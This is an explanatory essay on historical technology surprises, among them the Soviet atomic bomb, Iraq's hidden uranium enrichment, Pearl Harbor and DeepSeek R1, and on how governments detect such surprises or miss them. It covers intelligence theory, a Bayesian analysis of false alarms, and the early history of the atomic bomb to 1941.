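# Historical technology surprises and how governments detected them

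## What counts as a technology surprise, and how detection is timed

A technology surprise occurs when a new technical capability, its timing or its owner contradicts what a government was planning on. The first Soviet atomic bomb in 1949, the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 and the Chinese AI model DeepSeek R1 in 2025 all surprised officials in Washington. Governments try to anticipate such developments, or at least notice them quickly, by spying, running sensor networks, sending inspectors and reading what scientists and companies publish. The nuclear cases are among the best documented, because participants have written about them and governments have released many of the papers.

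On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, almost four years before the date American analysts had called most probable. Despite the bad forecast, the United States detected the test quickly. An American aircraft collected debris from the explosion five days later, on 3 September (Burr, 2009). President Harry Truman announced the test on 23 September.

In Iraq's case, the failure was in detection. Iraqi scientists began working in 1982 to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that bombs can use. They chose a method based on large electromagnets. Foreign governments learned of it about nine years later, in the spring and summer of 1991, from a defector and then from United Nations inspectors who entered the country after the Gulf War. Davis and Kay (1992), two of those inspectors, estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear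 Weapons Program* that the whole nuclear programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

### Four ways to be surprised

A government can be wrong about whether a technology is possible, when it will arrive, who will have it, or how they will make it.

Surprises about what is possible are rare. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) gives the discovery of prions in 1982 as an example. Most biologists had believed that anything infectious needed DNA or RNA to copy itself. Prions have neither, and they eventually forced changes in the rules for food and blood safety. Early reports of a breakthrough are also hard to tell from errors, as Langan Riekhof and Lin point out. Cold fusion, for example, would have been revolutionary if it had been real.

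By 1949 nobody doubted that an atomic bomb could work. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) counts the certainty "that the thing could be made to work" among the Soviet advantages that CIA analysts left out when they based their timetable on the American project. The timing of the Soviet bomb still surprised Washington. Sputnik was surprising more because of who launched it. According to Langan Riekhof and Lin, Americans thought a satellite was possible but did not expect the supposedly backward Soviet Union to launch one first.

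Iraq's method of enriching uranium surprised the world. The Iraqis used electromagnetic separation, starting from unclassified data from the American wartime bomb project, and hardly anyone abroad had considered that a country might return to this method in the 1980s. Davis and Kay call this a major intelligence error and blame national agencies, independent experts and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear sites. Because of this error, analysts who looked at a large complex at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, during the Gulf War didn't recognize it as an electromagnetic separation plant and took it for a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory.

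DeepSeek R1 was a surprise because of both who owned it and how it was built. American export controls had cut Chinese engineers off from the most advanced chips, so they tailored their software to the hardware they could get. Langan Riekhof and Lin think outside observers had assumed that the way to make progress was always to use better hardware.

### The Hoover definition

Langan Riekhof and Lin define a strategic technological surprise as a development in technology that unexpectedly breaks the core assumptions behind a government's plans, changes a strategic domain such as defence, and so forces a major response. They wrote their paper in May 2026 for the Tech Futures Lab, a group at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford. Stanford University (2026) reports that the group discussed surprises in the same terms at its first meeting that June.

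Their typology follows a technology through its life. The surprise can be the scientific breakthrough itself or its timing. It can also come later, when people use a technology in ways its makers never intended (hobby drones dropping grenades in Ukraine), or when the technology spreads faster than norms and standards can follow. The remaining categories are slow side effects, such as cancers from asbestos, and cascades in which several technologies combine, as the internet did with personal computers and smartphones.

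Detection is hard to date for many technology surprises. A side effect that builds up over decades, or the spread of the smartphone, has no single day on which a government could have noticed it. Breakthroughs, tests, launches and secret plants are easier to date, and the historical record on detection is mostly about those.

The condition that a surprise must prompt a major response causes a different problem. Langan Riekhof and Lin concede that it makes the label "somewhat discretionary", because a surprise then counts as strategic only if policymakers choose to respond in a major way. Iraq's separators would have been just as well hidden if the UN had not responded to them. For judging how well governments detect surprises, it is better to leave out the response and ask only whether the capability contradicted their planning assumptions.

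For Langan Riekhof and Lin, the surprised party has to be a decision-maker responsible for the policy concerned. Such a person can be surprised despite a warning, for instance because it came too early or described something that seemed improbable. Their main example is DeepSeek R1, which shocked policymakers in Washington but not most AI researchers, who had a more accurate picture of Chinese progress from papers, patents and commercial activity. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame a lack of regular contact between the officials and the researchers.

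According to a Hoover Institution commentary that generalises from the paper, warnings tend to be in the open record well before a surprise, and many surprises now come from civilian laboratories and firms. This fits DeepSeek much better than the Soviet atomic bomb. Steury writes that by March 1948, CIA officers in the field were reporting that outsiders could no longer learn anything useful from Soviet science.

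### Five dates and three measures

One part of a government can know what another does not, so there are several answers to when the government found out. Five dates distinguish them: when the effort or event began, when the first signal was collected, when its meaning was recognized, when leaders were told, and when the public was told. Burr's documents give all five for the Soviet test.

| Step | What happened | Date in 1949 | Days after the test |
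|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The Soviet Union explodes the bomb | 29 August | 0 |
| First signal | An aircraft's filters catch debris | 3 September | 5 |
| Recognition | An Air Force technical report concludes that it was a bomb | 19 September | 21 |
| Report to leaders | The Air Force chief of staff writes to the secretary of defense | 22 September | 24 |
| Public announcement | Truman makes his statement | 23 September | 25 |

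Event lag is the time between a test, launch, release or incident and a government's recognition of it. For the first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, it was three weeks. Further sampling, laboratory analysis and consultation took sixteen of those days. The CIA's estimating office was slower than the rest of the government. On 20 September, a day after the technical report, it issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

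Programme lag is the time from the start of a hidden effort to its recognition by an outside government. For Iraq it was about nine years, counting from 1982, when the Iraqis began to explore the method at their research site at Tuwaitha. The lag is only about a year and a half if the start is taken as January 1990, when Davis and Kay say separators were first installed in the industrial plant at Tarmiya. Most long programme lags are uncertain in this way, because outsiders work out the start afterwards, often from what the people who hid the programme choose to tell them.

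The programme lag for the Soviet bomb was short by comparison. Steury dates Stalin's decision to push for a bomb to 1945, and by February 1946 American intelligence had traced a group of German scientists to a research facility they had set up on the Soviet Black Sea coast. The United States knew about the effort but misjudged its speed.

That misjudgement is a forecast error, the gap between the date a government expected a capability and the date it arrived. Governments often give more than one date, so the size of the error can be disputed. In July 1948 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent Truman a memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, in which he called a Soviet bomb by mid-1950 "remotely possible" and gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. The error is just under four years if measured against mid-1953 and about ten months if measured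 against mid-1950. After the test, Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the estimate had been out by "a few months", but one senator on the committee called it a very bad mis-estimate. The senator's view was more reasonable, since a reader of the memorandum would plan on the most probable date.

Langan Riekhof and Lin say that the bomb came "at least five years" earlier than the estimates, but they cite this same memorandum, which does not support the figure. The memorandum was written five years before mid-1953, so they may have counted from its date instead of from the date of the bomb.

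A forecast can also be literally correct and still leave a government unprepared. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a comparison of American, British and West German assessments during the Cold War, gives an example from Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes the government's agreed intelligence assessments. In 1969 the committee predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability over the next five years. India exploded its first device five years and four months later. The committee had also promised policymakers at least six months' warning of any test other than a simple demonstration, but it gave no such warning.

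Analysts cannot remove all of this error by working harder, because spies cannot discover a decision that has not been made. An article in Good Authority, a political science publication, observes that a country's own leaders may not yet know whether they want nuclear weapons, or how fast.

### How outsiders find out

Detection depends on signatures, which are the physical, commercial or human traces of an activity that an outsider can observe. In 2005 the US National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* reviewed the methods for finding hidden nuclear work. Those methods, plus a few added for other fields, fall into eight families.

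- Physical sampling: technicians collect air, water, soil or dust and test it for substances that only certain activities release.
- Remote sensors pick up effects from far away, such as ground tremors, sound, flashes of light, heat or radio traffic.
- Imagery from aircraft and satellites shows construction, vehicles and the shape of buildings, and rather little of what goes on under a roof.
- Procurement records, such as orders and shipping manifests, show who is buying unusual materials or unusual amounts of ordinary ones.
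- Open publications, including scientific papers, patents and company announcements, show what researchers elsewhere are working on and how far they have got.
- Human sources are the agents, defectors, travellers and letter-writers who know something about the work from the inside or have seen part of it.
- On-site inspection puts experts into a facility, where they can take measurements, read the records and question the staff.
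- Voluntary disclosure: the owner simply tells everyone, as South Africa did in March 1993, when President de Klerk announced that his country had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them.

How well each method works depends heavily on the target. The National Academies estimate that a reactor making enough plutonium for about ten bombs a year gives off some 250 megawatts of heat, which infrared sensors on satellites can detect. A centrifuge plant that makes enough enriched uranium for the same number of bombs needs about 10,000 square metres of floor and 300 kilowatts of power, much like many ordinary industrial buildings. Finished weapons in a warehouse produce almost no detectable signs, and the surest way to find them is through someone who knows about them and talks. A single leak can be enough to expose a programme, and leaks are more likely during production than storage because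 production takes more people. South Africa's weapons programme reportedly employed about 1,000 people over its lifetime.

Detection methods also build on one another. Analysts had spotted Tarmiya in imagery before any inspector reached Iraq, but establishing what the buildings were for required a defector's testimony and a site visit.

### The nuclear background

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus by a neutron. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. In a bomb, this chain reaction grows explosively. Very few materials can sustain it. *Managing Military Uranium and Plutonium in the United States* (Bunn and Holdren, 1997) lists two isotopes of uranium and the isotopes of plutonium (isotopes are forms of one element that differ in weight). Uranium-235 is the only one of these that occurs in nature in significant amounts. The Office of Technology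 Assessment, a former research agency of the US Congress, describes making the material as the first and most difficult stage of building a bomb.

The difficulty with uranium is enrichment. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and a tonne of it contains only about 7 kilograms of uranium-235. The two isotopes are almost identical chemically, so a plant has to separate them by a weight difference of little more than one per cent, and usually has to repeat the step many times. In an example from the National Academies, a plant turns each tonne of natural uranium into 4 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent uranium-235, and about half of the original uranium-235 stays in the waste. At that rate it takes more than six tonnes of natural uranium to make 25 kilograms, the amount the IAEA considers sufficient for a first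 weapon.

Engineers can sort uranium atoms by weight in several ways, and each leaves a different signature. Gaseous diffusion plants, which push uranium gas through porous barriers, are enormous and use a great deal of electricity. Centrifuges spin the gas and need far less space and power. In electromagnetic separation, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*, magnets bend a stream of electrically charged uranium atoms. The lighter atoms bend more sharply and land in a separate collector. Enrichment is also dual-use, meaning that it serves both civilian and military purposes. Many power reactors run on lightly enriched uranium, so having a plant does not by itself show that its owner wants a bomb.

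Plutonium hardly exists in nature. A reactor makes it when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant extracts it chemically from the spent fuel. Reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is very hard to trap. An IAEA study cited by the National Academies estimated that, in stable weather, a continuous sampler could detect the krypton from a small plant more than 100 kilometres downwind.

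Fission products are the fragments left when nuclei split, and many are radioactive. A bomb that explodes in the open air scatters them into the wind. An underground explosion can trap most of them, but gases such as xenon may still seep out. Each radioactive fragment decays at its own known rate, so the proportions in a sample change over time, and a laboratory can use them to calculate the date of the explosion. In 1949, American scientists used debris collected over the North Pacific to date the Soviet explosion to between 27 and 30 August and to establish that the bomb had used plutonium.

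## Why warnings are missed: signals, noise and false alarms

Analysts who studied Tarmiya during the Gulf War had pictures of the right buildings but misidentified the plant. Most scholarship on such mistakes concerns surprise attacks, above all the Japanese attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941. Early researchers blamed such disasters on a lack of information, according to INSS (2025), an Israeli institute for security studies. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) offered a different explanation, which became the standard one.

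### Wohlstetter on Pearl Harbor

Wohlstetter drew heavily on the 39 volumes that a committee of Congress had published on the Pearl Harbor attack. The United States knew a great deal about Japan in 1941. Its codebreakers were reading secret Japanese messages under the code name MAGIC, and the press provided good coverage of the collapse of relations between the two countries. The CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor* quotes her conclusion that the Americans had the relevant materials but failed to see the raid coming "because of a plethora of irrelevant ones".

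Roberta Wohlstetter used "signals" for evidence that bears on the truth and "noise" for the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it. In *Nuclear Heuristics*, a collection of writings by Wohlstetter and her husband Albert, Zarate and Sokolski (2009) credit the couple and their colleagues with bringing the idea of a signal-to-noise ratio into intelligence work. In Washington, the signals about Pearl Harbor competed with a vast number of reports about the war in Europe, and many had several possible meanings. People later described some messages as unequivocal warnings of an air raid on Hawaii, but Wohlstetter found that they were ambiguous in the context of December 1941, and that a few did not even fit such a raid. There was also good evidence at the time for the wrong interpretations.

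An analyst in November 1941 had to judge which messages mattered without knowing that Japan would attack Pearl Harbor. Someone who knows about the attack can pick the relevant messages out of the file and wonder how anybody missed them.

Wohlstetter's full argument is more cautious than her best-known sentence. She adds that no person or agency ever held all the signals at once. The evidence was good enough to predict a war, but not the raid on Pearl Harbor. American officials correctly listed British and Dutch territories that Japan might attack from the sea, but none of their last estimates included Pearl Harbor. They also did not know the day or the hour, or how much risk Japan's leaders would accept.

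She concluded that governments have to make plans that work without certainty. L. B. Kirkpatrick, who reviewed the book for the CIA, found this too gloomy. He thought the United States had been unable to produce unified estimates in 1941, and that its postwar reforms had removed many of the weaknesses she described.

### Betts on why reforms disappoint

The political scientist Richard Betts (1978) argues in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that reorganizing intelligence agencies cannot prevent failure, because the evidence is ambiguous, the people judging it are ambivalent, and reforms weaken over time. Many proposed reforms also cause new problems.

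After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in October 1973, Israeli reformers proposed an intelligence adviser for the prime minister, a stronger research department in the foreign ministry and a central evaluation unit. The United States already had counterparts of all three, but American intelligence had also failed in 1973. Warning signs had been discounted that year because they contradicted finished analysis that played down the chance of war. During the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American decision-makers made the opposite mistake, paying too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to finished analysis. A rule that fixes one of these errors makes the other more likely.

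Betts blames leaders more than analysts. From 1980 he argued that surprise attacks often succeed despite ample warning, so the harder problem is getting governments to respond. In *Surprise Attack*, he traces missed opportunities to react before Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli wars, and attributes them to political leaders' disbelief. The warnings in these cases look clear now, but if Wohlstetter is right, they would look clear in hindsight whether or not they were clear at the time. Their clarity now is therefore weak evidence against the leaders.

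Other writers are less pessimistic. INSS's *Strategic Surprise*, part of an exchange with the historian Azar Gat, looks for ways to prevent surprise through better-prepared agencies instead of accepting it as almost inevitable. The disagreement is partly about degree. Betts claims that some failures will always occur, but reforms could still make them rarer. However, the CIA's review of his *Enemies of Intelligence* reports that he expects only marginal gains from better analytic procedures.

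### How new technology differs from an attack

Michael Handel's *Technological Surprise in War* (1987) opens with a complaint that inventors don't know what soldiers want and soldiers don't know what science could do for them. The complaint is about a country's own weapons, but this gap also matters for detecting foreign ones. Scientists are the most likely to recognize a foreign device from fragments of evidence, but officials with less technical knowledge usually decide what to look for.

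Governments have more time to detect a new technology than an attack. Japan settled on the Pearl Harbor raid only at the last minute, and Wohlstetter observes that intelligence predictions rest on moves that an opponent can almost always reverse. A bomb programme takes years, employs thousands of people and needs large buildings. But people know roughly what an attack looks like, whereas they may look for the wrong thing when watching for a new technology, as they did in Iraq.

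Intentions also matter less in technological surprises. Traditional military surprises have a perpetrator who means to surprise someone, as Langan Riekhof and Lin point out, while a technology can upset a government's plans without anyone intending it. Some cases mix the two kinds. When the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962, Americans already knew it had such missiles but were surprised that it dared to send them there.

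Military Strategy Magazine calls Handel's treatment of technological surprise unique, but says he left no theory of surprise. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that grew out of work on radar, gives a more exact account of how evidence gets lost in noise.

### What an alert is worth

A hypothetical sensor monitors a country for secret tests. It has a 99 per cent chance of raising an alert on the day of a test (its hit rate) and a 1 per cent chance of raising one on a day without a test (its false-alarm rate). The country carries out one test in five years. How worried should an official be when the sensor raises an alert?

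The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports one explanation over another. For an alert it is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate:

likelihood ratio = P(alert if there is a test) ÷ P(alert if there is no test) = 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, takes a simple form when one works in odds:

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

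Five years contain 1,826 days, so before an alert, the odds that any given day is the day of the test are 1 to 1,825. The alert multiplies those odds by 99, giving 99 to 1,825, or a probability of about 5 per cent. Counting the alerts gives the same answer. In five years the sensor will raise about 18 false alarms and, almost certainly, one real alert, so about one alert in 19 is real.

If a second, independent sensor of the same quality also raises an alert, the odds rise by another factor of 99, to about 5.4 to 1, or a probability of 84 per cent.

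This calculation depends heavily on the two sensors being independent, meaning that a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. If they share half of their false alarms, perhaps because the same weather affects both, about nine joint false alarms will occur in five years, and the probability of a real event after two alerts is only about 10 per cent. Agreement between two agencies is likewise weaker evidence if they agree because they have read the same report. Experts can also dispute an alert for decades when they can't agree whether independent evidence confirms it, as happened with a flash that an American satellite recorded in 1979.

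Operators can detect more tests by lowering the threshold, the reading at which the sensor raises an alert, but this also causes more false alarms. The table is based on the assumption that readings on quiet days and on test days follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres 4.65 standard deviations apart. That distance allows the 99 per cent hit rate and 1 per cent false alarm rate in the example.

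| Threshold | Hit rate | Daily false-alarm rate | False alarms in five years | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.9% | 5.9% | about 108 | 0.9% |
| As in the example | 99% | 1% | about 18 | 5% |
| High | 94.1% | 0.1% | about 2 | 34% |

Lowering the threshold cuts the chance of missing the test from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. It also adds about 90 false alarms, so alerts come roughly every two and a half weeks instead of every three months. To get more hits without more false alarms, the operators need a better sensor or an additional source.

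The right threshold for an alert depends on the action that follows it. A 5 per cent chance is worth acting on if the loss averted would be more than about 19 times the loss from acting on a false alarm. Sending an aircraft to collect air samples easily meets this condition, but bombing the suspected test site does not. Follow-up checks such as air sampling are so useful because little is lost if the alarm is false.

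In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) applied Bayesian reasoning to Pearl Harbor and found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which the Americans misinterpreted. A fleet may be quiet because it is in port or because it is on its way to attack, so the value of silence as evidence depends on how much more likely it is from an attacking fleet than from one in port. They also found that the probability of any particular attack was fairly low, but that the consequences were serious enough to make such a calculation useful to decision-makers.

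Bayes' rule offers less protection when the starting odds are wrong. In 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal judgement agreed among the US intelligence agencies, stated that Iraq was continuing its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Langan Riekhof and Lin link this judgement to Saddam Hussein's past use of such weapons, past deceptions and obstruction of inspectors. After the invasion, American forces found no evidence of the programmes. Saddam's history was real and gave analysts good reason to start with high odds, but high starting odds can make even weak evidence seem conclusive.

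### Other ways to lose a warning

Mirror-imaging is the habit of expecting others to take the route one would take. The CIA relied on the American project for its timetable for the Soviet bomb, and analysts watching Iraq in the 1980s fixed on centrifuges. The habit is partly justified, since their own country's experience may be the only complete example analysts have. It does the most damage when analysts leave out a possibility altogether. If they give a method starting odds of zero, no evidence can raise them, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

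The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American research group, uses the term "fundamental surprise" for an event that nobody had considered possible. An intelligence service takes longer to recover from this kind of surprise because it has to change what information it collects and how it analyses it, not just read existing reports more carefully.

Warnings also get lost between specialists and decision-makers. Before Pearl Harbor, only a few senior people saw the MAGIC messages, and only briefly. None had time to study them critically, and each assumed that the others had interpreted them in the same way. The Navy's war planners were rivals of its intelligence officers, and Wohlstetter describes a general American prejudice against specialists that made it hard for them to be heard. Officials may also have too much to read. Betts, who was briefly a junior member of the National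 Security Council staff, writes that even he never had time to read all the analyses relevant to his work.

A leader who hears a warning may have a policy that conflicts with it. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* cites research which found that American intelligence gave clear warning of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam in 1968 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. On this account, presidents and defence officials failed to heed the warnings because they were pursuing other policies. Better sensors would not have helped much, and it is not obvious that consulting more people would have either. Betts notes that when every side gets an equal hearing, the wrong arguments gain strength along with the right ones, and leaders without expertise then have to choose between experts.

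Alarm fatigue is the loss of trust that follows repeated false alarms. Grabo's manual *Warning Intelligence* lists this "cry-wolf syndrome" among the hazards of analysis. Wohlstetter examines how American alerts in June, July and October 1941 affected reactions in December. In a more direct case, the Israeli command rated an attack more likely in May 1973 than it would in October, and no attack came in May. Betts reports that the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost so much credibility over the May alarm that in October, when he was right, he could no longer argue effectively with his intelligence officers.

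An official who has seen 18 false alarms from the hypothetical sensor can reasonably trust it less and should expect the next alert to be false, but it is a mistake to stop checking. If officials ignore half of the alerts at random, a sensor with a 99 per cent hit rate becomes a warning system with a hit rate of just under 50 per cent. American technicians kept checking in 1949, and followed up the alert from the Soviet test after 111 false ones.

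Forecasters who predict that nothing will happen usually look competent. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and boasted that he was "only wrong twice". A correct warning, meanwhile, can look like a false alarm if the defender mobilizes in response and the attacker then calls off the attack. Warnings about technology are less prone to this problem, because a rival who learns that others have spotted his bomb programme still has the programme, though he may delay a test or hide the work better.

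### The objection: too little information

Ariel Levite, in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987), challenged the view that victims of surprise usually have the information they need. In Levite's view, some failures occur because intelligence services collect too little good evidence, so that even careful analysts would miss the attack without any noise to mislead them.

Wohlstetter's account gives this some support, since she concedes that no American estimate listed Pearl Harbor as a target. Her critics also compare Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway, six months later. Before Midway, American codebreakers supplied specific information about Japanese plans. Admiral Chester Nimitz believed it, prepared for the attack and won. The comparison suggests that better information made the difference.

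By the Battle of Midway in June 1942, the United States and Japan were at war, and nobody needed persuading that Japan might attack an American base. Both the information and the willingness to believe it had improved since Pearl Harbor, so comparing the two battles cannot show how much each contributed. Betts answered Levite in *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy* (1989), and Levite published a response the same year.

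Another reply is that poor collection often starts with poor judgement. Agencies have limited aircraft, agents and translators, and they send them where they expect to find something. If they don't expect an attack on Hawaii, they won't search the sea north of it and will collect little evidence of one. This argument is weaker when a country works hard to hide its activities. In 1948, CIA officers were certainly looking for information on Soviet science, but they found it closed to them.

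The National Institute for Public Policy sides with Wohlstetter and treats Pearl Harbor as plainly a misreading of signals, given American sanctions on Japan and Japanese aggression in Asia. Those were reasons to expect war, but hardly reasons to expect carrier aircraft over Hawaii that Sunday. Much of the dispute goes away when these two predictions are separated. Washington had enough information to predict that Japan would attack somewhere, but probably not enough to predict that it would attack Pearl Harbor, or when.

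### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers can disagree about whether intelligence agencies foresaw an event. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* credits American intelligence with a clear warning of the Tet Offensive, while Langan Riekhof and Lin write that analysts saw the build-up but did not expect a major offensive during the holiday. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues that warning outcomes range from full success to complete failure. A government may get the event right and the timing wrong, so it makes sense to assess each separately.

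- Reports dated before the event. If the file already contained evidence that was much more likely under the true explanation than under its rivals, the failure lay in analysis or response. If everything in it fitted the rivals equally well, the failure lay in collection.
- What finally led to recognition. A new source, such as a defector or an air sample, points to a shortage of information. If somebody reached the right answer by rereading old material, the information was already there.
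- The judgement of other people who had the same evidence. If specialists saw the event coming and policymakers did not, as with DeepSeek R1, the weak link lies between the two groups.
- Requests for information. If an agency asked for evidence on the right question and could not get it, the target was well hidden. If nobody asked, mirror-imaging is a better suspect.

Hindsight can distort explanations of missed warnings, because the investigator knows which reports turned out to matter. One remedy is to give analysts who do not know the outcome the complete file, including the noise, and similar files from periods when nothing happened. If they pick out the real case much more often than chance, the signals were strong enough to use. If they raise the alarm just as often over the quiet periods, better analysis of that file would not have prevented the surprise. This test is hard to run on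 Pearl Harbor, because analysts would recognise it, but easier on an obscure weapons programme with the names removed.

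## The atomic bomb, 1939–1945: warning letters and wartime spying

In 1939 the American government had no efficient way of hearing from scientists, according to the Nuclear Museum. Its first warnings about an atomic bomb came from physicists acting on their own. Chemists in Berlin had split uranium at the end of 1938, and laboratories elsewhere confirmed the result in January 1939. In March, George Pegram of Columbia University telephoned the Navy Department and arranged for officials to meet the physicist Enrico Fermi. The Navy expressed interest and asked the scientists to keep it informed. Nothing else came of the meeting, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history published in 1945.

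### The Einstein–Szilard letter

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In July 1939 he and fellow Hungarian Eugene Wigner consulted Albert Einstein, whose opinion a president would take seriously. They also talked to Alexander Sachs, an economist who could reach Franklin Roosevelt in person. Szilard most likely wrote the resulting letter to Roosevelt, according to the notes in Hypertextbook's *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997). Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*, writes that Einstein was deeply involved in drafting and revising it.

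Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, was cautious about the bomb. He wrote that scientists could almost certainly start a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium in the immediate future, and that it would produce vast amounts of power. He thought bombs were conceivable but "much less certain". One bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, but it might well be too heavy for an aircraft. He gave no estimate of a bomb's weight, cost or completion date. He asked only for someone to keep government departments in touch with the physicists, a supply of uranium ore, and help in raising money for experiments.

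His evidence about Germany was that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that the son of a senior German official worked at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin, where scientists were repeating American experiments. Neither fact was strong evidence of a bomb project, since a country preparing for war might hoard any scarce material. Still, the suspicion was about right. The physicist Werner Heisenberg later wrote, in a passage included in Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, that by September 1939 the German army had nuclear physicists working on atomic energy under Kurt Diebner.

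Sachs did not see Roosevelt until 11 October, 70 days after the date on the letter. Roosevelt took Sachs's aim to be seeing that "the Nazis don't blow us up", and told an aide that the matter required action. Ten days later a new Advisory Committee on Uranium held its first meeting under Lyman Briggs, director of the Bureau of Standards.

The committee reported on 1 November that an atomic bomb was a possibility, and recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. In February 1940, Briggs told the White House that the Army and Navy had provided $6,000. At the next meeting, on 28 April, members discussed a report that a large section of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute was now reserved for uranium research. The Americans had therefore learned of the German programme within about seven months of its start. Most of those present seem to have thought the work should go faster,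 but they made no definite recommendation because they were waiting for a measurement on graphite.

Graphite slows neutrons, which helps sustain a chain reaction in ordinary uranium. It was the right material to study for a reactor, and most of the American effort was aimed at producing energy. The first sizable contract, for $40,000, came in November 1940. By November 1941 officials had approved sixteen projects costing a total of about $300,000. By comparison, the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which worked on radar, had a budget of several million dollars.

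### A bomb small enough to fly

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, considered what would happen in a lump of pure uranium-235. Neutrons arise throughout the lump but escape only through its surface, so a larger lump keeps a larger share of them. Above a critical size, each fission causes, on average, more than one further fission, and the lump explodes. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) put the critical size at about one pound and expected an explosion equal to 1,000 tons of dynamite. They thought that separating the uranium would take several months at best and that the cost was "certainly not prohibitive".

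Their critical mass was far too low, although their analysis was fundamentally sound, according to *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024). Small errors in the physics have a large effect on this number. The critical radius is roughly proportional to the distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus, and mass grows with the cube of the radius:

critical mass ∝ (distance a neutron travels)³

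A physicist who thinks neutrons travel half as far as they do will underestimate the critical mass by a factor of eight. Frisch and Peierls called the critical size their only uncertainty and said that experiments on a small amount of separated uranium could settle it.

They also listed what to look for in Germany: activity at the uranium mines, purchases of uranium abroad, and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented the best method of separating isotopes. They warned that the separation plant might be too small to attract attention. They also thought it possible that no German had had the idea, in which case a leak of their memorandum could supply it. They could see no effective defence except a bomb to threaten in return, and they recommended starting work at once because it would be too late to begin when Germany was known to have one.

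A British committee with the code name MAUD spent more than a year testing the idea. Its members began with "more skepticism than belief", they wrote in the *MAUD Committee Report* (1941), reproduced by the Nuclear Museum. By July 1941 they were convinced. They expected a bomb with about 25 pounds of uranium-235 to equal 1,800 tons of TNT, and they estimated that a plant costing some £5 million could make enough for three bombs a month. Imperial Chemical Industries, a British company, estimated that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. Einstein had pictured a weapon carried by ship, but the committee thought the bomb's firing mechanism would weigh no more than a ton, so a modern bomber could carry the weapon.

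### Roosevelt's decision

Vannevar Bush, who ran the American wartime research organization, and his colleague James Conant saw drafts of the British report informally that summer. The physicist Mark Oliphant came from Britain and pressed the case. The official copy reached Conant on 3 October 1941, and on 9 October Bush presented the British findings to Roosevelt and Vice-President Henry Wallace. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told Bush to move as quickly as possible on research and development, but not to start production without further approval.

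On 6 November a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton reported that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, and that separating enough would cost $50–100 million. This report was not fully independent of the British MAUD report, although Smyth treats them as independent evaluations because Compton's committee never received the British text. Compton had discussed the subject in September with Conant, who had seen the British drafts, and Bush had asked Compton for figures on critical mass partly to check the MAUD results, as the Department of Energy explains.

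| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Date on Einstein's letter, 2 August 1939 | Sachs sees Roosevelt, 11 October 1939 | 2.3 months |
| Uranium Committee's report, 1 November 1939 | Briggs reports the first $6,000, 20 February 1940 | 3.7 months |
| Briggs reports the first $6,000 | Officials sign the $40,000 contract, 8 November 1940 | 8.6 months |
| Frisch–Peierls memorandum, March 1940 | MAUD report, 15 July 1941 | about 16 months |
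| MAUD report | Official copy reaches Conant, 3 October 1941 | 2.6 months |
| Official copy reaches Conant | Roosevelt tells Bush to go ahead, 9 October 1941 | 6 days |

Bush had known the substance of the report for weeks or months, so the last step was slower than it looks. Roosevelt made this decision two years after Sachs's visit and about nineteen months after the memorandum.

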